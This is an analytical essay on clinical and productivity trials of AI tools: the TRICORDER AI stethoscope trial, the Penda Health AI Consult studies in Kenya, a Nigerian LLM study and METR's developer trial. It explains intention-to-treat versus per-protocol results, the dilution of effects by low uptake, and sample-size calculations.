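On the per-protocol analysis, the ratios were 3.45 for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 for valve disease. These differences are large, but random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. Clinicians usually have a reason to listen to a patient's heart, whereas the comparison group could include patients who came about a sore knee, because its members did not need to have been examined with a stethoscope.

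Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the device has no effect and that doctors diagnose heart failure within a year in 30 of every 1,000 patients who consult them about breathlessness and in 5 of every 1,000 who consult them about something else. If half of the patients examined with the device are breathless, and a tenth of the comparison group are, the diagnosis rates will be 17.5 and 7.5 per 1,000. The rate among examined patients would be 2.33 times as high, entirely because of whom the clinicians chose to examine.

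Matching probably doesn't fully remove this bias, because the records are unlikely to capture everything that led a clinician to use the device. A GP may notice swollen ankles or a patient's laboured walk from the waiting room without entering a code for it. The two groups did need adjustment, since the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. Florian Klinglmueller quotes this description from the paper in a comment under Lumley's article.

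Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* gives the raw counts for the intention-to-treat comparison as 1,342 new cases in the practices with the device and 1,984 in the others. These are rates of 1.9 and 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients, a ratio of 0.82. The published ratio is 0.94, presumably because the statistical model adjusts for differences between practices. The interval around 0.94 allows for chance differences between practices, but the interval around 2.33 does not account for bias in who was examined.

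### The larger figure came out first

Bachtiger presented the trial in *TRICORDER* (2025) at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Madrid, which opened on 29 August 2025. According to Lumley, the presentation used the per-protocol comparison. On 31 August, BBC News reported that people with heart failure were 2.33 times more likely to have it detected when examined with the device. The article also appears as The Star's *AI stethoscope could detect major heart conditions in seconds* (2025). Readers could easily have taken this figure for the randomised result, because the article described a comparison of patients from 96 surgeries with patients from 109. The wording also implied that researchers knew who had heart failure in each group, when they knew only who had been diagnosed with it.

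Galvin (2025), in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds*, reported that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device regularly after a year, and that about two-thirds of the patients it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it. But the article wrongly described all 1.5 million registered patients as having symptoms of heart failure, which made the evidence look far larger than it was.

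The trial had already finished by then, so the intention-to-treat result did not depend on further data. The protocol, published that May, had specified that the arms would be compared by intention to treat. *The Lancet* published the full paper in late January 2026. By that time the press had reported the 2.33 figure alongside NHS plans to introduce the stethoscope in south London, Sussex and Wales.

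The earlier figure remained in circulation after the main result was published. *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), an announcement by the manufacturer, Eko Health, reports the per-protocol increases but not the intention-to-treat result. It also quotes Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior author, as saying that the findings show AI can "improve population-level outcomes", but diagnoses did not improve in the two populations the trial compared. Peters declared in the protocol that he advises Eko Health, though the company had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

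The researchers themselves are more careful, reporting that introducing the stethoscope did not significantly increase detection, but that its use was "independently associated" with higher detection. Patrik Bächtiger said in Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) that such tools help to find heart conditions earlier, "but only if they are used". Lumley credits the researchers with putting the intention-to-treat analysis first, but criticises the journal for announcing that the stethoscopes "show promise". He accepts that the per-protocol difference could reflect a real benefit, but objects that the evidence for it depends on how well the researchers matched the groups, and that the randomised evidence is compatible with an increase of only 2%.

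Lumley is right about what the trial established. The researchers' explanation could still be true, since low use can hide the effect of a good device. But we can check how well it fits the numbers.

### How low use dilutes an effect

Let *D* be the number of diagnoses that the practices would have made without the device, and let *u* be the share of them that would have arisen among people whom clinicians examined with it. Suppose its use multiplies detection by *r* in that group and changes nothing for anyone else. The practices then make *D*(1 − *u*) + *Dur* diagnoses. Dividing by *D* gives

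overall ratio = 1 + *u*(*r* − 1).

Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, or one for every 55. If the people they examined had only average risk, *u* was about 0.018. With *r* = 2.33, the overall ratio is 1 + 0.018 × 1.33, or about 1.02, so a device that more than doubled detection when used would have raised diagnoses across these practices by about 2%.

The true *u* was probably higher. Patients registered with these practices had an average age of about 44, and heart failure is mainly a disease of older people. Clinicians were more likely to use a stethoscope on patients who were old or breathless, so the people they examined would have accounted for more than 1.8% of the diagnoses. Repeat examinations of the same patient would lower *u*, as would examinations late in the year, which left less time for a diagnosis to follow. But such examinations would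 have to be very common to cancel out the difference in risk.

For each value of *u*, the third column of the table gives the largest *r* that fits the upper limit of the intention-to-treat interval, 1.02. The last column gives the number of patients each arm would need, over one year, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect if *r* = 2.33. This calculation uses a rate of 2.3 diagnoses per 1,000 control patients and ignores clustering.

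| *u* | Overall ratio if *r* = 2.33 | Largest *r* that fits a ratio of 1.02 | Patients needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 1.02 | 2.1 | 12 million |
| 0.05 | 1.07 | 1.4 | 1.6 million |
| 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 430,000 |
| 0.20 | 1.27 | 1.1 | 120,000 |

The effect on the whole population is proportional to *u*, so the number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/*u*², and halving uptake roughly quadruples it. At the lowest value of *u*, the two arms together would need 24 million patients. The width of TRICORDER's published interval suggests that clustering increased the number needed by about half, which would raise the total to roughly 36 million, about half the population of Britain.

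The same arithmetic also casts doubt on the 2.33. Even with low use, a doubling of detection fits the main result only if clinicians targeted the examinations poorly. If they used the device mainly on people with symptoms, as press reports of the trial said, *u* could easily have been 0.10. The expected ratio would then have been 1.13, which is well outside the trial's interval and which TRICORDER was just large enough to have a good chance of detecting. If *u* was as low as 0.018, the result hardly limits *r*, but clinicians must then have used the device on people at no more than ordinary risk.

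Both intervals could contain the true value, for example if *u* = 0.05 and *r* = 1.35. Chance could also have lowered the intention-to-treat ratio. Most plausibly, the device either helped somewhat when clinicians used it, but much less than the headlines suggested, or made little difference.

### A plan that depended on an implausibly large effect

The protocol assumed that each practice, with an average of 8,500 patients, would examine at least 60 eligible patients a year with a stethoscope. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise in diagnoses from 0.62 to 0.79 per 1,000 patients a year, an increase of 27%, although the protocol gives it as 22%. If clinicians examined 60 people of average risk in each practice, the device would have had to increase detection among them about fortyfold to produce that rise. Even if those people had ten times the average risk, it would have had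 to increase detection almost fivefold.

Clinicians performed 12,725 examinations with the device, an average of 133 per practice and more than double the minimum the plan assumed. Heart failure was also about four times as common in the control arm's records as the protocol had assumed, so the trial had enough diagnoses to count. The effect was difficult to detect because the trial measured it across whole practice populations, and clinicians had used the device on only a small minority of those patients.

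Researchers could reduce this dilution without giving up randomisation by restricting the analysis to a group they can identify in the same way in both arms, such as people over 65. Clinicians would probably examine a larger share of this group, and a patient's age does not depend on whether the practice has the device. The result would apply only to that group, but a health service could choose to offer the device only for them.

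### Why clinicians stopped using it

Use varied widely around the average of 133 examinations per practice. Pillay, in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!*, reports that the five practices that used the device most made 34% of all recordings, and that one practice alone made nearly a fifth. The other 91 practices therefore averaged about 92 examinations each in a year, fewer than two a week. The 972 clinicians who used the device averaged about 13 examinations each.

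Nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the stethoscope by the twelfth month, according to Pillay. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* (2025) reports that 70% had stopped or used it infrequently. The figures are compatible because the second includes practices that still used it occasionally.

To make a 15-second recording, a clinician had to open the app on a phone, connect it to the stethoscope, and hold the device still in the right place, sometimes trying again for a clean signal. The clinician then had to type the result into the patient's record by hand. In Medcalf's article, Mihir Kelshiker attributes the decline in use at some practices to these steps and to poor links with electronic records. Pillay reports that when researchers asked what would most increase use, clinicians ranked integration with the record system above payment.

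False alarms may also have contributed. After each positive result, the GP had to arrange a blood test and reassure a worried patient, and about two-thirds of these patients did not have heart failure. That rate is reasonable for a first test, but a GP who uses the device once a month could go most of a year without it detecting a case.

Kelshiker and colleagues wrote in the protocol that clinicians might stop using the device sooner because the trial did not require them to use it. They planned a review after six months and listed possible remedies, including repeat training, moving stethoscopes to other practices and connecting the system to electronic records. One trigger for action was an average below five recordings per practice per month. The average over the full year was about 11, and nearly 8 without the five heaviest users, even though many practices stopped using the device during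 the year. The share of practices with no recordings in a given month would have been a better trigger.

Pillay contrasts TRICORDER with EAGLE, where the algorithm ran within the ECG system and he describes uptake as nearly complete. That describes only the analysis, as half the patients flagged in EAGLE had no echocardiogram. Automatic software removes one step that a busy clinician might skip. AI Consult, which advised clinicians in Kenya, also ran in the background of the record system, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

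### A verdict on the device or on its introduction

The intention-to-treat result measures the effect of everything the practices received, including the stethoscope, the app, one training session and the guideline, when clinicians were free not to use them. A health service that offers the same package to similar practices on the same terms should not expect a measurable rise in heart failure diagnoses within a year. A version that writes its findings into the record automatically might produce a different result, but TRICORDER did not test one.

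Several of the reasons clinicians gave for stopping concern the device itself, not just how it was introduced. It used a separate phone app, and its signal was hard to capture. These are as much a part of the product as its algorithms, but they would not show up in a test of accuracy on recordings that researchers had already collected.

It is also uncertain whether the algorithms performed well in these practices. Klinglmueller reads the full paper as showing that they caught only 20% to 40% of cases, while correctly clearing more than 90% of people without disease. He could not find how the researchers determined who had disease, so these figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, a negative result could falsely reassure a GP who would otherwise have ordered a blood test.

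Studies in which researchers ensured that someone used the device have had more favourable results. The Nigerian trial in the earlier meta-analysis of ECG screening also used an AI stethoscope, which doubled detection of a heart muscle disease linked to pregnancy, according to *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*. Hinze describes another study in which 357 patients were examined with both an ordinary stethoscope and an AI-enabled one. Only 13 patients had significant valve disease, of whom the AI stethoscope detected 12 (92.3%) and the ordinary one detected 6 (46.2%). Trained study staff used the AI stethoscope in place of the GPs, and several of the researchers had worked for its manufacturer.

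A flag also leads to a diagnosis only if the patient gets the tests that follow. Kelshiker and colleagues note in the protocol that only 10% of patients in England complete the recommended path to a heart failure diagnosis on time. Some people the stethoscope correctly flagged may still have been waiting for a scan when the year ended. A longer follow-up might have captured their diagnoses, but more examinations with the stethoscope would not have helped them.

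A second randomisation could separate the device's accuracy from its uptake. Clinicians would record the 15-second signal from any patient they chose, and a computer would then decide at random whether to show them the algorithms' answer. Clinicians would have chosen to examine every patient in both groups, so their choice of whom to examine could not bias the result. Researchers could also use the hidden answers to identify flagged patients in both groups, as in EAGLE. Such a trial would measure what the answer adds once a clinician has made the recording, and would need far fewer patients than TRICORDER because *u* would be 1. It would not show how often clinicians would make the recording in an ordinary week, which TRICORDER was well designed to measure.

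## AI advice for clinicians in Kenya: better decisions without a measurable gain for patients

At Penda Health, a chain of low-cost private clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians using the first version of an AI tool had to click a button to get advice from a large language model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that they did so in only 46.8% of consultations between July and September 2024. Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run automatically. Two large studies of the new version found better clinical notes, but neither found a clear benefit to patients.

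### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya. They study for three years, then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat patients of every age and often have no doctor to consult. At Penda they type into an electronic record during the visit. Each time they finish with one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines), the system sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of problems at each level of severity.

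The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means the model found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the officer may still leave the record unchanged. If the officer changes the record, the model checks it again.

Penda put a lot of work into timing the AI's checks, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. It first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was quick, and Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

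NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes one case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### Fewer errors, according to doctors who read the notes

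From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

The error rates come from a random sample of 5,666 of these visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Its first two columns are approximate because they are derived from the published relative reductions and the numbers of visits needed to avert one error.

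| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These reductions are the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to act on its alerts. At the start, clinicians with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the control group, whose alerts the system logged but did not display. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches, tracked each clinician's unresolved alerts and told clinicians how they ranked. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group. In the first month,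 before this campaign, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with AI, with an interval from an 11.1% reduction to a 3.0% increase.

When two doctors on the panel rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement usually makes a difference between groups harder to detect, but a systematic preference for fuller notes could create an apparent one. Notes were longer with AI, at about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where a rater cannot tell whether the clinician failed to ask a question or failed to write down the answer.

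Patients reported little difference. Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit as part of its normal service, and 3.8% of those treated with AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (P = 0.23). Only 38.5% of patients answered, so this comparison is weak. The panel of doctors found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet roughly 96% of the patients who answered felt better within about a week, so most of those errors cannot have mattered much to how patients felt in the short run.

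### Counting treatment failures

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to measure patient outcomes. It ran at 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Randomising officers instead of patients limited contamination between the groups. Neither group received extra encouragement or rewards.

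The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient sought primary care again with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or came to harm, for instance through a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants who did not know the patient's arm telephoned on days 3 and 14. Two family doctors from a panel of six, also unaware of the arm, then judged each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement they could not resolve.

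| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), a difference that was not statistically significant. It is puzzling that the adjusted estimate favours AI, because treatment failed for more patients in the AI arm.

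### How the adjustment reversed the comparison

The counts in the table give a raw odds ratio of 1.08. Such a reversal can happen when two arms draw their patients from different clinics. The following hypothetical trial has 2,000 patients in each arm.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 failures among 1,500 (3.0%) | 20 failures among 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 failures among 500 (0.8%) | 15 failures among 1,500 (1.0%) |
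| Both clinics | 49 failures among 2,000 (2.5%) | 35 failures among 2,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are common. A fair comparison is between patients from the same clinic.

At some clinics in the Kenyan trial, patients were split between the arms almost as unevenly. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the control arm, Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. Penda's rollout had avoided the most extreme imbalances by splitting the clinicians within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues describe randomising officers in blocks of four, six or eight but do not mention balancing the arms by clinic.

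Their model allows for these differences by giving every clinic and every officer a separate baseline:

log odds of failure = *a* + *b* × AI + clinic term + officer term,

where AI is 1 for patients of officers with the tool and 0 for the others. The adjusted odds ratio is e raised to the power *b*. The officer terms make the interval wide enough to reflect the clustering. They also reduce the influence of a few busy officers with many failures, who count for more in the raw totals.

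If AI really lowered the odds of treatment failure to 0.77 times their usual level, the 102 failures in the AI arm would have been about 132 without it. Patients in that arm would therefore have been about 1.4 times as likely to fail treatment as those in the control arm, even without the tool. The eight clinics that supplied more patients to the AI arm than to the control arm account for 70% of the AI patients and 32% of the controls. For clinics alone to explain the reversal, the underlying failure rate in these eight would have to be about 2.6 times the rate in the other eight. A smaller gap would be enough if differences between officers, or larger differences among the eight, explained the rest.

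Such a gap is possible, since clinics serve different neighbourhoods and patients may find it easier to return to some than to others. But the paper does not give the number of failures by clinic and arm, so readers cannot check whether there was one. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems because, with an average of 12 failures per clinic, their model pulls each clinic's estimate strongly towards the overall average. They have promised to deposit data and code for replicating the results within a year of the paper's publication in June 2026.

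Adjusting for the clinic is sound in principle, and the adjusted estimate is a better guide than the raw one, but it depends on a model and its interval includes no effect. NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Readers could not tell from this that, before adjustment, the AI arm had eight more failures than the control arm. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, while the raw counts show 1.5 more per 1,000.

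### A trial large enough to detect a halving

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. For a comparison of two proportions, the usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.01, *n* is 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300. The assumed design effect of 1.5, which accounts for similarities among patients of the same officer, raises this to about 3,500. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients gives almost 3,900 in each arm, or 7,700 in total. The target of 9,000 was about 1,300 higher than this.

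The formula divides by the square of the difference, so smaller effects need far larger trials. The table applies the same assumptions to other effect sizes.

| Outcome | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Total patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure, reduced by a quarter | 2.0% | 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure, reduced by 13% | 2.0% | 1.74% | 142,000 |
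| Hospital admission or death, halved | 0.37% | 0.18% | 43,000 |
| Hospital admission or death, reduced by 30% | 0.37% | 0.26% | 135,000 |

Halving treatment failures was an ambitious target. Penda's rollout reduced treatment errors by about 13%. If every treatment failure came from such an error, and the tool was no better at preventing harmful errors than harmless ones, failures would also fall by about 13%. Many failures have other causes, including illnesses that get worse even with perfect care, so the fall would probably be smaller. The planners could not have known the 13% figure, because the trial began four days after the rollout study ended.

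During the trial, its sponsor, the global health nonprofit PATH, commissioned two outside academics to calculate how many patients the trial would need to study serious events. They concluded that detecting modest differences would require more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author and PATH's chief AI officer, gave NPR a figure of about 139,000. The team decided not to extend the trial.

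The failure rate in the control arm was 2.0%, and the trial had planned for 2%. Agweyu and colleagues nevertheless attribute part of the imprecision to a lower failure rate than they had expected. The trial had about as many failures as its plan required, but the effect was smaller than the one it was designed to detect. The interval narrowly rules out a halving of the failure rate, which would be an odds ratio of about 0.49, because its lower end is 0.55.

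The trial's estimate of harm is also imprecise. The adjusted odds ratio for hospital admissions and deaths was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial cannot rule out a near-doubling of the odds with AI assistance. The abstract nonetheless describes AI assistance as "safe", and reviewers attributed none of the 33 admissions and deaths to it.

### Patients missing from the main analysis

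Of the 10,591 eligible patients who agreed to take part, 9,347 entered the main analysis. The rest fall into several groups:

- 570 saw a clinical officer who had not consented to the trial
- 306 saw officers from both arms
- 254 saw more than one officer from the same arm
- 90 could not be reached afterwards, 61 of them in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm
- 13 had no matching electronic record
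- 11 withdrew

Agweyu and colleagues call this an intention-to-treat analysis and state in their methods section that it keeps patients who saw officers from the wrong arm. But their results and flow diagram show that they left out patients who saw officers from both arms. They also left out 254 patients who saw several officers from the same arm, although it was clear which arm these patients belonged to. Patients who see several officers may be sicker, or may have come back for a review, so these exclusions could have removed treatment failures from the count. The 254 patients were split almost evenly between the arms (130 with AI and 124 without), which makes a serious bias less likely.

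The per-protocol analysis gave the same odds ratio to two decimal places, but this is little reassurance because it differs from the main analysis by only 33 control patients, one of whom had treatment failure.

A configuration error also gave some control officers access to AI Consult in 45 visits, too few to matter. Earlier exposure may have mattered more. Every Penda clinician could use the first version in 2024, and half had the second version until four days before the trial. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, about half of the control officers who had been in the rollout had just spent up to 11 weeks with the tool. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned from it. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult and did not fall among those without it. If control officers kept applying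 what they had learned, the difference between the arms would have been smaller.

### Research staff in an ordinary clinic

Officers used AI Consult under ordinary conditions, working their normal shifts with their existing record system, and they could ignore any of the AI's suggestions. The trial would score high on both PRECIS-2 flexibility domains.

Recruitment and follow-up were further from routine. Research assistants screened 17,626 people and obtained written consent before the consultation. They excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency care, could not be phoned later or had come for a planned check-up. A clinic would not normally call patients on days 3 and 14, or call again daily when nobody answered, as the trial did. Being asked whether symptoms have cleared up may also prompt worried patients to go back. This would happen in both arms, but it could change how often failures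 occur.

In return, the researchers lost fewer than 1% of patients to follow-up, whereas Penda's routine calls in the rollout study had missed more than 60%. Clinic records alone would also have missed patients who went elsewhere. The loss of realism was probably worth it for an outcome that affects one patient in 50.

### What officers did with the advice

The family doctors on the panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the note and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. All three differences were highly significant.

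More specific measures of care did not improve. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the plan, had named high blood pressure, diabetes, malnutrition in young children and antibiotic prescribing as areas where the tool might help. The trial found the following:

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
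| Feverish patients prescribed an antibiotic | 76% | 79% |
| Feverish patients whose antibiotic treatment was right, including none where none was needed | 42% | 46% |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Of those, started on treatment | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| Assessed young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 38% | 36% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and some of the groups were small. For example, the antibiotic figures cover only 315 patients. Officers with AI classified significantly fewer adults as at risk of diabetes (50% compared with 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had identified some of these people as already diabetic, but the trial did not test this explanation.

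The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. It rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases. It must have objected to at least 289 of the 573 partial responses, even if it also objected to every case in which officers followed the advice fully or not at all. Officers therefore left much good advice unused, which would dilute any benefit. Coaching like that used by Penda during the rollout might increase compliance, but a health service would also have to pay for it.

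The earlier safety review shows why it would not be ideal for clinicians to follow all of the model's advice either. Agweyu and colleagues had doctors examine 1,469 records in which clinicians used the first version. The doctors judged 115 of the model's answers (7.8%) to contain harmful advice. Some or all of that advice reached the final notes in 67 cases (58%), though the researchers found no patient who came to harm as a result. The model's advice led clinicians to correct only about a fifth of the risky plans in their original notes, and they changed nothing in 62% of visits. Clinicians seem to have been no better at rejecting bad advice than at accepting good advice.

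AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient in model fees. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI arm (95% confidence interval 4 to 25), mainly because officers chose cheaper drugs, according to the University of Birmingham. That saving would more than cover the model fees, but not necessarily software development, training and support. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, from among several categories of medicine, so the result needs confirmation. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both arms, and patients were equally satisfied.

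### Did care improve, or only the notes?

Several things could explain why notes improved without a measurable gain for patients. The simplest is that the tool did not help patients. The trial was too small to distinguish this from a reduction in treatment failures of a fifth or more, which would be well worth four cents.

Two weeks may also have been too short to show a benefit. Njeri's diagnosis of a heart defect might save a child's life without preventing a treatment failure within 14 days, and the benefits of treating high blood pressure take years to appear. But the trial should still have shown the first steps towards a long-term benefit, and officers with AI did not detect or treat more high blood pressure, which makes this explanation less convincing.

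Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI had less to improve because Penda's care was already good. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, and according to Korom and colleagues, an earlier system of automatic reminders raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. This is hard to reconcile with the panel's finding of treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI, unless most of those errors were harmless. Either way, 98% of control patients avoided treatment failure, so there was little room for a better result. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care conditions clear up by themselves, which would also limit any gain from AI.

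The choice of outcome could even have biased the result against the tool. In the rollout study, patients prescribed an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients prescribed only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient who expected an antibiotic and did not get one may go back to a clinic. If symptoms have not yet cleared, that visit could count as a treatment failure, even if the advice to withhold the drug was correct.

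Reviewers may have mistaken better notes for better care. The record system let officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may have been grading some of the model's own wording. The treatment plans included real prescriptions, so the reviewers were not grading style alone. But they had only the record, so they could not know what an officer had failed to notice.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with less training than a doctor saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. The study covered 660 visits, but because of a software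 fault, the doctor saw the two plans in random order only for the last 491.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and revision lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points (interval from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2). Omitted medicines became slightly less common and useless tests slightly more common. The results of laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection were similar. After the model's comments, workers ordered fewer needless malaria tests and more needless tests for the other two conditions, but detected no more disease.

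Senior doctors from a university and a teaching hospital then reviewed the written plans for 59 of these patients. They judged that the revisions reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The clinic doctors who had met the same patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. These figures do not describe patients in general, because Abaluck and colleagues chose patients for whom the clinic doctors had rated the original plan as especially harmful or the two versions as very different. Much of the disagreement between the two groups of doctors concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The senior doctors, who were better trained, may have judged these patients' future risks more accurately, or the clinic doctors may have known from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment would not work.

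The Nigerian workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers, saw patients outside their usual duties and used a prototype, so the result may not hold in Kenya. But Penda's results follow the same pattern. People who read the notes found clear gains, while researchers could not confirm any in specific treatments or in patients. The notes did improve, but this probably overstates the improvement in care, so ratings of notes are a poor substitute for patient outcomes when a health service is deciding whether to adopt such a tool.

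## Software developers on their own projects: when people refuse the control arm

Penda could withhold AI Consult from half of its clinical officers because it controlled the record system in which the tool ran. Researchers do not have that control over software developers, who choose their own tools and can decline to work without them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran two trials in which experienced developers did some of their own work with AI and some without. In the first, AI slowed developers down, although they believed it had sped them up. In the second, so many developers were reluctant to work without AI that METR called the results unreliable.

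### Sixteen developers, 246 tasks and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

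Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both among the strongest models at the time.

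The coin flip applied to tasks, so each developer worked under both conditions and differences in skill between developers could not distort the comparison. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance because the time needed to finish an agreed task is harder to inflate than a count of output. Earlier studies of real work had counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (bundles of changes that a developer submits for review), and had found increases of 14% to 51% with AI. These counts can rise without more work getting done, for instance if AI writes the same function at greater length. In METR's trial, developers added 47% more lines per hour of predicted work when they could use AI.

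Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), after adjusting for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The raw averages differed by more, 34%, because slightly harder tasks happened to be randomly assigned to the AI group.

| Change in completion time with AI | |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
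| Forecast by the developers before each task | −24% |
| Estimated by the developers after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They misjudged only how AI would change those times, and they barely improved on this with months of experience. A developer does each task once, with AI or without it, so nobody sees how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking the output, waiting and doing nothing visible. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, which could make it feel quicker, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

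Developers also reported their own completion times. But noting how long a task took is much easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions, and other ways of measuring time gave similar results.

### Ordinary work, with an unusual ban

Much of the first trial was pragmatic. Developers worked on tasks they wanted to finish anyway, in an order they chose, and submitted the results to their project's usual reviewers. When a task allowed AI, they decided whether to use it. They did so in about 84% of these tasks in the recordings the researchers examined. The researchers still counted the other tasks in the AI group, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

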